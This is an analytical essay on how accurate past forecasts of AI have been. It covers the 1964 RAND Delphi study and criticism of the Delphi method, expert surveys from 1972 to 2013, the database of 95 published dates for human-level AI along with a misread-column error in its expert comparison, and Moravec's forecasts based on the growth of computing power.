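Gordon and Helmer gave exact dates for some items and plotted the rest on a chart in order of median date. An item without an exact date must therefore fall between two known years, and the table uses those years as limits where necessary. Dates come from the automation panel unless marked otherwise, and the years in brackets enclose the middle half of the answers.

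| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops linked to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974 to 1979 | Card networks were authorising payments electronically by the mid-1970s | About right |
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | A Canadian system translated weather bulletins from 1977; good translation of general text took until about 2016 | Right for one narrow use, otherwise about 40 years early |
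| Widespread automatic decisions by management, for industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977 to 1997) | Software sets many prices and stock levels, but people still make national plans | Half right, and too vague to date |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979 to 1990 | By 1979 an experimental program, MYCIN, could match specialists on a few infections; doctors did not adopt it | Right as a demonstration |
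| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979 to 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners sold well from 2002; no robot does general housework | At least 36 years early |
| Machine that comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 (1984 to 2000) | General programs that can read a question and its diagram date from the early 2020s | At least 30 years early |
| Automated highways and adaptive autopilots for cars | 1990 to 2010 | Driverless taxis work in some cities; automated highways do not exist | Missed |
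| Newspapers sent to the home and printed there | 1990 to 2010 | Newspapers went online in the 1990s, and people read them on screens | Right about delivery, wrong about printing |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 (1985 to 2600); science panel 2020 (1990 to never) | Implants let some paralysed people control a computer but do not make anyone cleverer | Missed so far |
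| Education by recording information directly on the brain (science panel) | 2600 (1997 to never) | Nobody has done it in people | Still open |

The grade for translation depends heavily on the wording of the forecast. The science panel also forecast automated translators, with a median between 1971 and 1983, but did not mention grammar, so a generous scorer could count the crude translation programs of the 1970s as a success. The automation panel specified correct grammar, which those programs could not produce for general text.

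The medical item has a similar problem, because it is unclear whether a working prototype is enough or whether doctors have to use it. Some panellists had doubted that automated diagnosis would come within 20 years, because some symptoms are hard to quantify and because bacteria and viruses keep changing, so someone would have to keep revising the rules. These were sensible objections to a program like MYCIN, which relied on hand-written rules.

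Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, judged the 1964 RAND study more favorably. She counted translators among the many predictions that came true, but she checked only whether things had happened, not whether they had happened on time. By that standard, a forecast is more likely to count as correct the longer one waits. A forecast that translators will exist by the late 1970s helps someone plan for the 1980s only if the date is roughly right.

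The panel predicted well when a task mainly required machines to store and transmit records, but badly when it required general language, perception or working in untidy surroundings. This resembles the contrast between Shannon's success in predicting components and Simon's failure in predicting chess. A sceptic who answered "not before 1990" to the items on grammatical translation, household robots and IQ tests would have been more accurate than the panel on all three, except for the translation of weather bulletins.

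A lack of relevant expertise may have been part of the problem. The 82 respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers. Gordon and Helmer's list of professions does not include computer scientists, whose field barely existed, and they admitted that nobody could be equally competent on every question. But AI specialists would probably not have done much better, given what Simon and Good were predicting at about the same time.

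The automation panel also forecast when automated offices and services would displace 25% of the existing work force, and its median date fell between 1974 and 1979. Almost all its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. Most thought countermeasures such as retraining would prevent severe disruption.

Employment in the United States instead grew by about 40% between 1964 and 1979. Growth on that scale is hard to reconcile with the loss of a quarter of all jobs, although machines may still have displaced some workers. One respondent had commented during the study that there was "no relation between level of technology and level of employment".

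The panel also expected something like a worldwide guaranteed income. Its median date was 2024 for international agreements that would use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum, with the middle half of the answers between 2018 and 2100. No such agreement exists. As Bauman points out, a few countries have experimented with basic incomes, but those experiments are far from the international agreements the panel described.

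### Criticism of the Delphi method

Delphi is meant to bring opinions together, and the measured spread of answers did narrow. When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the final spread between the quartiles was typically five eighths of the original. The automation panel converged least, ending with 73% of its original spread.

The reason the opinions converged is less clear. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation figures imply that 26 people took part, of whom only four answered all four questionnaires and eleven answered just one. Some of the late arrivals were volunteers from other panels. The range for the IQ machine may therefore have shrunk between the third and fourth rounds because some panellists changed their minds, or because different people were answering.

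Changes of wording also had a large effect. In the second round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel simply when drugs that alter personality would be in popular use, and the median answer was 2050. As they revised the description, the median fell to 2000 in the third round and to 1983 in the fourth. The answer moved by 67 years in a few months, so either the panel had no firm opinion to begin with or its members understood the question differently.

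Gordon and Helmer acknowledged these weaknesses. They thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous and that changes in membership had hindered agreement. They also accepted the complaint that medians leave out a lone dissenter who may turn out to be right. A Delphi study is meant to protect dissenters by passing their reasons on to everyone else, but Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for those reasons and had given the panels too little chance to criticise them.

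Gordon and Helmer did reject one objection. A panellist had worried that if announcing an event's probability changes that probability, it seemed nobody could state it correctly. They replied with simple mathematics. Let f(x) be the probability that the event will happen if someone announces that its probability is x. If announcements have no effect, f(x) is constant. It rises with x when forecasts are self-fulfilling and falls when they are self-defeating. Provided that f has no sudden jumps, there is some value x₀ for which f(x₀) = x₀, so a forecaster who announces x₀ will be correct. This shows that a correct forecast is possible but doesn't help anyone find it, and there may be several correct answers when forecasts are self-fulfilling.

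The harshest criticism of Delphi also came from RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found that researchers chose their experts unsystematically, so nobody could repeat a study with an equivalent group. Vague questions led to ambiguous results, and panellists gave snap judgements on complicated issues. Experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laymen.

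Sackman also doubted that the agreement was real. When people learn what the majority thinks and are then asked to reconsider, some will move towards the majority simply because it is the majority. He called this "manipulated group suggestion". Gordon and Helmer had partly conceded this ten years earlier, when they described the feedback as a mild form of anonymous social pressure.

His main complaint was that hardly anyone had compared Delphi forecasts with what happened. He advised governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown by experiment that it worked. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

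Delphi's defenders replied in 1975. Joseph Coates, who worked on assessing new technologies, argued that Sackman had missed the point, because people turn to Delphi for considered judgement on questions that nobody can answer by measurement. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but said that Sackman was wrong to blame the method. Gordon and Helmer had already made the most practical defence in 1964, when they argued that planners would rely on expert opinion anyway and that committees and casual guesses had the same faults in a worse form.

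Goldschmidt's reply is fair but limited, since better questions and a stable panel would have removed only some of the problems with the RAND study. Coates's reply is little help to anyone who wants dates. If a panel names 1990, its forecast can prove wrong, whatever else its members gained from the exercise.

Later experiments give the defenders some support. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with a simple average of individual answers, and Delphi was more accurate in 12 of 16 comparisons. But many of those experiments used students and questions whose answers the experimenters could look up. The results suggest that discussion by questionnaire can help people pool what they know. In 1964 nobody knew how to build a machine that could understand an IQ test, so there was little relevant knowledge to pool.

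### The surveys of 1972 and 1973

In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a simpler exercise, a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They estimated when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Dates implied | Position in 2026 |
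|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 | Wrong |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Wrong |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not contradicted |

Nobody claims that any machine had reached the adult human level in every area by 2022, so well over half of the respondents named a period that was too early. The others may already be right, if the claims about the newest models in 2026 are true. The organisers do not seem to have asked how confident the respondents were, so we cannot check their calibration.

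The median answer falls in the 20-to-50-year group. If the answers in that group were spread evenly, the middle respondent expected human-level machines in about 2014, 42 years after the survey. The true interval is at least 50 years and perhaps much longer, so the middle respondent was too optimistic, but only mildly so by the standards of the period. Good's 1970 forecast was 24 years, and Minsky's 1967 forecast was a generation.

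Only about a quarter of the people in the survey thought human-level AI was about 20 years away, which is hard to reconcile with the familiar story that the field always thought so. The result is also a reason to doubt Darrach's report in *Life* that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers in 1970. Perhaps he talked mainly to the enthusiasts, or perhaps opinions changed quickly over the next two years.

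The second explanation has some support. According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s, if not sooner. The American government had already stopped funding machine translation by 1972. So we can't infer from the survey what the same people would have answered in 1960, when the founders were making their boldest predictions. The survey does show that researchers were already cautious before the Lighthill report of 1973.

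In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, four researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute used the Delphi method to ask AI experts about products instead of human-level machines (Firschein, Fischler et al., 1973). They divided AI into areas and proposed hypothetical products for each. The experts then estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale.

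Firschein and colleagues improved on the RAND study by asking for two dates. Having both dates would have settled the argument about medical interpretation, where a program worked in the laboratory in the 1970s but never became a normal part of medicine. They also asked whether each application was possible and whether it was desirable. They wrote that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought.

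After that, researchers seem to have lost interest in surveying experts about when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, and he found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. When a journalist asked John McCarthy about it in 1977, he said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take five to 500 years. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it fairly reflects how hard it is to predict when a conceptual breakthrough will come.

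### Surveys from 2006 to 2013

Surveys resumed in the 2000s, often at conferences. In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop, and 123 people there answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, predicted dates for several milestones, including passing the Turing test. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford surveyed 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence.

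Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom then ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, with 170 respondents. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt scientific progress.

| Survey | What people were asked to date | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
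|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Not asked | After 2056, or never | Not asked |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The entries are medians, except for AI@50, where participants chose from a list of periods instead of giving probabilities. At that conference, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". The 5% who expected success within ten years had been proved wrong by 2016. Success before 2056 would prove the "more than 50 years" group wrong, but nobody can confirm that they were right until then.

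Few of the other dates have arrived. The 10% date in Müller and Bostrom's survey passed in 2022 without a machine that met their definition. This isn't a failed forecast, since events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

The Turing test is the only milestone in the table that can reasonably be said to have been reached. If the three-party experiments of 2025 count as success, it was reached 15 years before the AGI-09 median, so a group of enthusiasts for general AI was too pessimistic. Turing's own prediction had been 25 years too optimistic. The AGI-09 comparison is tentative, because the respondents may have had a harder test in mind than five minutes of chat. If human-level AI arrived in September 2026, as Huang and Brockman claim, the median forecasts in all four surveys were too late. If it is still decades away, they may turn out to have been about right.

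The combined date of 2040 in the largest survey also depends on who replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 31% answered. Seventy-two of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford, and their median date for even odds was 2040. Only 29 came from people on a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, and their median was 2050. If the two groups had replied in equal numbers, the combined date might well have been several years later.

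## The database of 95 published dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection of published AI predictions comes from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two contractors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the online literature and assembled 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012. Unlike a survey, the database includes only people who chose to publish their predictions. It is the usual evidence for the claims that AI is always about twenty years away and that experts predict its arrival no better than amateurs, though the second claim turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet.

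### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Many of the 257 predictions had no date. Some were philosophical arguments, for example that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Armstrong and Sotala could read 95 of them as saying when human-level AI would arrive, and few of those gave a year with a probability attached. Stuart Armstrong therefore reduced each one to a single year, which he called its "median" estimate. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, set out his rules:

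- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported a group of experts, he took the date of the middle expert.
- If the forecaster dated only something below or above human level, such as a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it.

He defended the last rule by arguing that the list had few predictions of subhuman or superhuman AI, and about equal numbers of each.

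I. J. Good's forecasts show how much the rules can matter. His 1970 range of 1984 to 2004 becomes 1994, which was also his best guess. His 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" is harder to code. The date is 2000 if the phrase sets a deadline, but 1982, the midpoint, if it describes a range starting in 1965. Armstrong acknowledged that he had to make judgement calls on phrases like "during this century".

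The data also included his own 2007 prediction of AI for 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by. He published the spreadsheet in two versions, one without his estimates, and encouraged other people to work out their own dates from it.

### What the dates looked like

The 95 dates varied widely. Predictions were often fifty years apart, and seven were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that, without those seven, the standard deviation (a measure of how far the dates typically lie from their average) was 26 years.

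The spread of predicted dates is good evidence that many individual predictions were poor, since when two people name years half a century apart, at least one must be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence against the predictions as a group. AI Impacts, a research project on when and how advanced AI might arrive, argues in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that individual forecasts can miss by decades while the whole collection stays fairly informative.

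Two features of the data also inflate the spread. The predictions come from six decades, so two people who said AI was twenty years away, one in 1960 and the other in 2010, count as disagreeing by fifty years. People also had different machines in mind. When the interviewer Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans, Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people. Nils Nilsson instead estimated when AI could do around 80% of human jobs.

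Of the 95 predictions, 34 named a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In his first write-up of the data, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong noted that the predictions gradually tapered off after that, with a slight bump at 50 years and twelve predictions more than 75 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala then compared experts with non-experts. By their count, 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 2014 paper added that the standard deviations were 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 had a similar distribution of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise didn't help in predicting dates, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the old ones.

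### The misread column

The public spreadsheet has no column for whether each predictor was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out where the 2012 paper's two groups, experts and non-experts, had come from. One column recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, with eight possible entries, among them "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions and something else for the other 33, which matches the sizes of the two groups. Sotala agreed that somebody must have read "expert authority" as "is an expert".

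As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covered experts who relied on their own intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. The other 33 predictions came from experts who used models or arguments and non-experts who used almost anything else, plus some restatements and unclear cases. The paper had mostly compared people who appealed to authority with people who didn't.

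Five people are counted as both experts and non-experts: Good, Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber. This overlap could help explain why the two groups make similar predictions, but the repeats make up only a little over 10% of the data. Grace also found misclassified entries, with the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter listed as non-experts and the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach listed as an expert.

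Grace thought that being an expert and using "expert authority" were still fairly closely related, with only about ten obviously dubious entries, though she considered another thirty dubious for other reasons. That was too many for the comparison to show much about experts, but it does suggest that predictions look much the same whether or not people give reasons. She doubted this was very interesting, since people like Kurzweil mention their reasons on some occasions and not others, without changing their date much.

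The comparison of experts with non-experts is therefore no longer valid, including the standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. The correction does not affect the 26-year spread of all the dates, the 34 predictions in the 16-to-25-year band or the pattern among the 15 failures, because none of them used the column. The database no longer gives any reason to think that experts and amateurs are equally bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but the correction does not show that experts are better.

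Armstrong accepted the correction and counted the predictions again, using a version of the data that AI Impacts had cleaned and sorted into four groups. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, and "AI researchers" are everyone else in the field.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
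| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The similarity largely disappears when people are sorted into sensible groups. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and half of the "others" named dates more than 75 years away. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others", but he called the data "incredibly sparse". The groups do seem small, since the percentages fit sizes of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. If AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead, a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would appear by chance about one time in nine.

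### How the error survived

AI Impacts marked the finding about experts as doubtful in June 2015, and Grace published the full explanation in May 2016, but the finding is still cited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of the 95 predictions to show that AI forecasters have a poor record, and repeats that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" without mentioning the correction. The same paragraph quotes Herbert Simon's 1960 sentence about machines doing any work a man can do, but omits the discussion of jobs that surrounded it.

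The error does little harm to Shah and colleagues' argument that nobody should be confident about when AGI will arrive, because the wide disagreement among the predictions supports it just as well. The error would matter more to a reader who took the sentence as a reason to ignore AI researchers altogether. Sarma and colleagues cite the same research only to show that predictions tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and they warn that the dataset is limited.

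### The cleaned set of 65

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the changes made to the data before Armstrong's recount. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, predictions that were not really about general AI, and some entries that seemed to come from a biased search. If someone had made two predictions less than ten years apart, it kept only one. It also added a few predictions the original search had missed. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 predictions to 65.

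AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single date with two. Judging by the person's statement, the first is the latest year in which human-level AI is less likely than not, and the second is the earliest year in which it is more likely than not. Someone who says "AI will arrive in about 2045" gets 2045 for both. Someone who says only "we won't have it by 2050" gets 2050 for the first and nothing for the second.

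This helps when, for example, one person says in 2000 that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says it will come "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing. Armstrong's rules give the first prediction a date of 2100, but if he reads the second as a range from 2000 to 2100, its midpoint is 2050, fifty years earlier. Under AI Impacts' method, both people think AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2100.

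The two-date method has the opposite weakness. If someone says that AI will obviously exist before 3000, AI Impacts records 3000, even though the person may well expect it this century. A date in the "more likely than not" column is therefore an upper limit on when the person thinks the odds become even.

The choice of method changed the median only modestly. Armstrong's dates had a median of 2030 both before and after the cleaning. With two dates per prediction, the median is 2033 for the last year in which AI is less likely than not and 2037 for the first year in which it is more likely than not. The averages changed much more, from 2040 for the original single dates to 2067 for both of the new ones, because a few very distant dates raise them.

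AI Impacts then compared the groups, using the year in which AI becomes more likely than not. Among predictions made from 2000 onwards, the median was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers, a gap of 18 years. The median was 2030 for the six futurists and 2101 for the six "others".

One likely reason for the gap is that people who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests, based on judgement rather than measurement, that this selection for optimism might move a median forecast around two decades earlier, which is about the size of the gap. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier than the others. If they did, their predicted dates would be earlier even if both groups expected human-level AI to take the same number of years.

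The cleaned set gives some support to the common view that AI's founders were optimistic. All six predictions made before 1980 had horizons shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

This calculation assumes that the six predictions were independent, but the early AI researchers were a small community who knew one another's views, so their errors were probably related. The database also leaves out the period's doubters. Armstrong noticed that people in the early days of computing were quite willing to say that AI was impossible, and a prediction of "never" has no date to record. Later doubters were a little more likely to say "in a century or two", which can be recorded as a date. The early predictors who gave dates were optimistic, but the data exaggerate the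 contrast between their period and later ones.

### Who is in the data

About 70% of the 65 predictions come from the three circles that Muehlhauser identified. He counted five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from Kruel's interviews and 29 from everyone else. These counts add up to 75, not 65. The last count should probably be 19, because the first three add up to 46, which is 71% of 65.

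More than a third of the dates come from Kruel's interviews, which are an odd fit for a collection of public statements. He asked everyone roughly the same questions within about two years, so the interviews resemble a survey. His respondents included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but also a historian and a neurobiologist.

The 18 futurists had been discussing the subject with one another for years, so their predictions are not 18 independent opinions. A participant in an online discussion of the 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, had the impression that forecasters rarely cited one another and that many dates were individual guesses. This is some evidence of independence, although people can absorb a common view without citing it.

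Muehlhauser also came across several forecasts that belonged in the collection but were missing from it. He noted that the contractors had gathered much of the collection without seeing the original texts, and he had often found that secondary sources on this subject did not match the originals.

### Public statements and surveys

People who think AI is near may be more inclined to publish a prediction, because they have something exciting to say. For this reason, a commenter on Armstrong's first write-up suggested separating people who had volunteered their views from those who had been asked. AI Impacts later made a comparison like this, matching each of several surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people.

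| Survey | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Survey later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | 11 years |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | 7 years |
| Oxford, 2011 | 2033 to 2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| Klein | 2030 to 2062 | 2050 | Within the range |
| AI@50 | 2051 to 2062 | 2056 | Within the range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | 23 years |

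AI Impacts concluded that survey dates are about a decade later than dates from public statements. The gap averages just under ten years across the four rows with a single figure. The true gap could be larger, because survey respondents are asked directly for the year in which the odds become even, while people making public statements may mention a later year that they were discussing.

But the decade depends heavily on the last row. Most of the people in William Bainbridge's survey were neither AI researchers nor futurists, so AI Impacts compared the survey with statements by "others", using a median of 2062. However, its figures for the groups give a median of 2101 for recent statements by "others". (AI Impacts kept editing the dataset, so the two numbers may come from different versions.) With 2101, the Bainbridge survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements, and the average difference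 over the four rows would be zero.

The two rows from Kruel don't help much either, because his interviews are in both columns. The only clean comparison between a survey and a single group is therefore AGI-09, where the difference is seven years. Volunteered predictions are probably somewhat too early, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Predicting AI before one's own death

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that forecasters hope to be saved. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, stated this idea as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming it after MIT researcher Pattie Maes and writer Joel Garreau. The "point" is the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime, and the law is usually taken to mean that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before it.

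Maes looked at people who publicly predicted that humans would be able to upload their minds into computers. According to a story Kelly heard through Rodney Brooks, each of them predicted it for the year they would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts the story and notes that, according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of expected death, about 18% would have fallen in that window, so the result is close to what one would expect if forecasters paid no attention to their own deaths.

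If everyone expected to live to 80 and followed the law, a 40-year-old would predict AI in 40 years and a 60-year-old in 20. The horizon would shrink by one year for each year of age, so the correlation between age and horizon would be close to −1. In the cleaned data, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

Many people predict human-level AI within their own lifetimes, and Kelly's small search found the same for the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technology begins to change radically fast. Fear of death isn't needed to explain this weaker version of the law, because anyone under fifty who thinks AI is 20 or 25 years away will probably expect to live to see it.

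Maes could still have been right about uploading, but nobody can check because the data is lost. AI Impacts suggests that hope may distort predictions of uploading more than predictions of human-level AI, because an uploaded mind might survive the death of its body, whereas human-level AI would not directly save anyone.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

The last popular claim is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. The usual explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but late enough that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered the 34 predictions in their database that put AI 16 to 25 years away to be weak evidence for the claim.

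The share of 34 out of 95, or 36%, is far above what an even spread of horizons would produce, but that does not by itself show a special attraction to twenty years, because any set of forecasts with a typical value will be denser near it. If horizons were spread evenly from 1 to 100 years, a ten-year band would hold 10% of them, and if they were spread evenly from 1 to 50 years, it would hold 20%.

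A fairer comparison is a smooth curve with a single peak and a long tail, such as a lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the horizons follow a bell curve. If the median is 30 years, as in AI Impacts' data, and about two thirds of the horizons fall between half and twice that (15 to 60 years), the curve puts about 24% of predictions between 16 and 25 years ahead. That would be 23 of the 95. The actual number is 34, so there seems to be some extra bunching.

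The 15-to-25-year band looks unusually full partly because it contains both 20 and 25, which are round numbers that people like to use, and because the original data count some people more than once. Armstrong also chose the band after looking at the data, which tends to make a band look fuller. He had started with a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, found that it did not quite fit, and noticed that 15 to 25 worked better.

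The bunching is harder to find in the cleaned data. The same curve would put about 34% of predictions between 10 and 25 years ahead, and Armstrong's recount found 36%. That band is wider, so it could hide a small peak around twenty years. AI Impacts found weak evidence of a preference for dates roughly twenty years ahead and little evidence that a bias causes it.

The word "always" also implies that the horizon stays the same over time. In the cleaned data, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon is 0.13, so if anything, later forecasters gave slightly longer horizons. Predictions from before and after 2000 are spread over the following years in much the same way. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the lack of change is not very striking.

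Even a constant horizon is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks each year brings a 3% chance of the necessary breakthrough will see a 50% chance of it within about 23 years. If it has not come ten years later and they still believe in 3%, their answer will again be 23 years. By then, though, they should suspect that the true chance is lower, which would lengthen the horizon. Armstrong took the constant horizon as a sign that recent forecasters shared their predecessors' biases, but it could equally mean that forecasters had learned little in the meantime about how far away AI was.

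The 15 failed predictions add less to the case than they seem to, because of censoring. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was about 40 years or less, and one made in 2005 only if its horizon was about seven years or less. Armstrong replied that the failed group had no very long horizons because nobody in the database had given one of more than 50 years before the 1990s. His reply accounts for horizons above 50 years but not for those between 25 and 50, many of which had not yet come due in 2012.

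Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so "failed" meant only that a prediction's date had passed. When Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions resembled the rest, they were showing that forecasters with earlier and later dates had put human-level AI a similar number of years away. This is a reason to wonder whether the later forecasters knew any more than the earlier ones, but it doesn't show that their predictions will fail too. The median of Armstrong's dates is 2030, so at least half of the 95 predictions are still open.

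Since 2020, forecasts of AGI have not stayed twenty years ahead. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The predicted wait fell from roughly fifty years to seven, although the site uses an easier definition of AGI than many researchers do.

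## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Few of the experts in the surveys and the database showed how they reached their dates. A smaller group of forecasters calculated theirs from the growth of computing power. Their method has separate steps, so a reader can check each one and see where a forecast went wrong.

### How the calculation works

1. Estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain.
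2. Measure how fast the computing power that a fixed sum buys is growing.
3. Calculate when that sum will buy enough power to match the brain.
4. Assume that researchers will have suitable software by then, or soon afterwards.

The first three steps only date the hardware. The fourth turns the result into a forecast of human-level AI.

People usually call the trend in step 2 Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. As Bostrom points out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Moore was actually counting components on a chip. In 1965 he noted that the number doubled every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Forecasters therefore have to choose a doubling time. If it stays constant, the formula for step 3 is:

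years = doubling time × log₂(required power ÷ available power)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. If the brain needs eight times the available power, that takes three doublings.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. A retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching a whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴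 instructions per second.

Moravec wanted to know when a computer costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine, because he thought such machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990, and the required power was 100 million times greater, which takes 26.6 doublings. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

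| Doubling time | Wait from 1990 | Date | Extra wait if the brain needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26.6 years | 2016 or 2017 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 39.9 years | About 2030 | 5 years |
| 24 months | 53.2 years | 2043 | 6.6 years |

Moravec's own forecast was that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, close to the middle row.

The method is attractive because, as the last column shows, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the predicted date by only 3.3 doublings, regardless of the starting point. But changing the doubling time from 12 to 24 months delays the predicted date by more than 26 years.

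### Estimates of the brain's power

Unfortunately, the brain estimates differed by much more than a factor of ten.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimate of the brain's computing power had changed. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. Ten years later he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

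Moravec's estimate would have been 10¹², a hundred times lower than the one he published, if he had scaled by neurons instead of volume. According to the 1998 paper, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, a thousand times as many. With a doubling time of 18 months, the lower estimate would make the forecast date ten years earlier.

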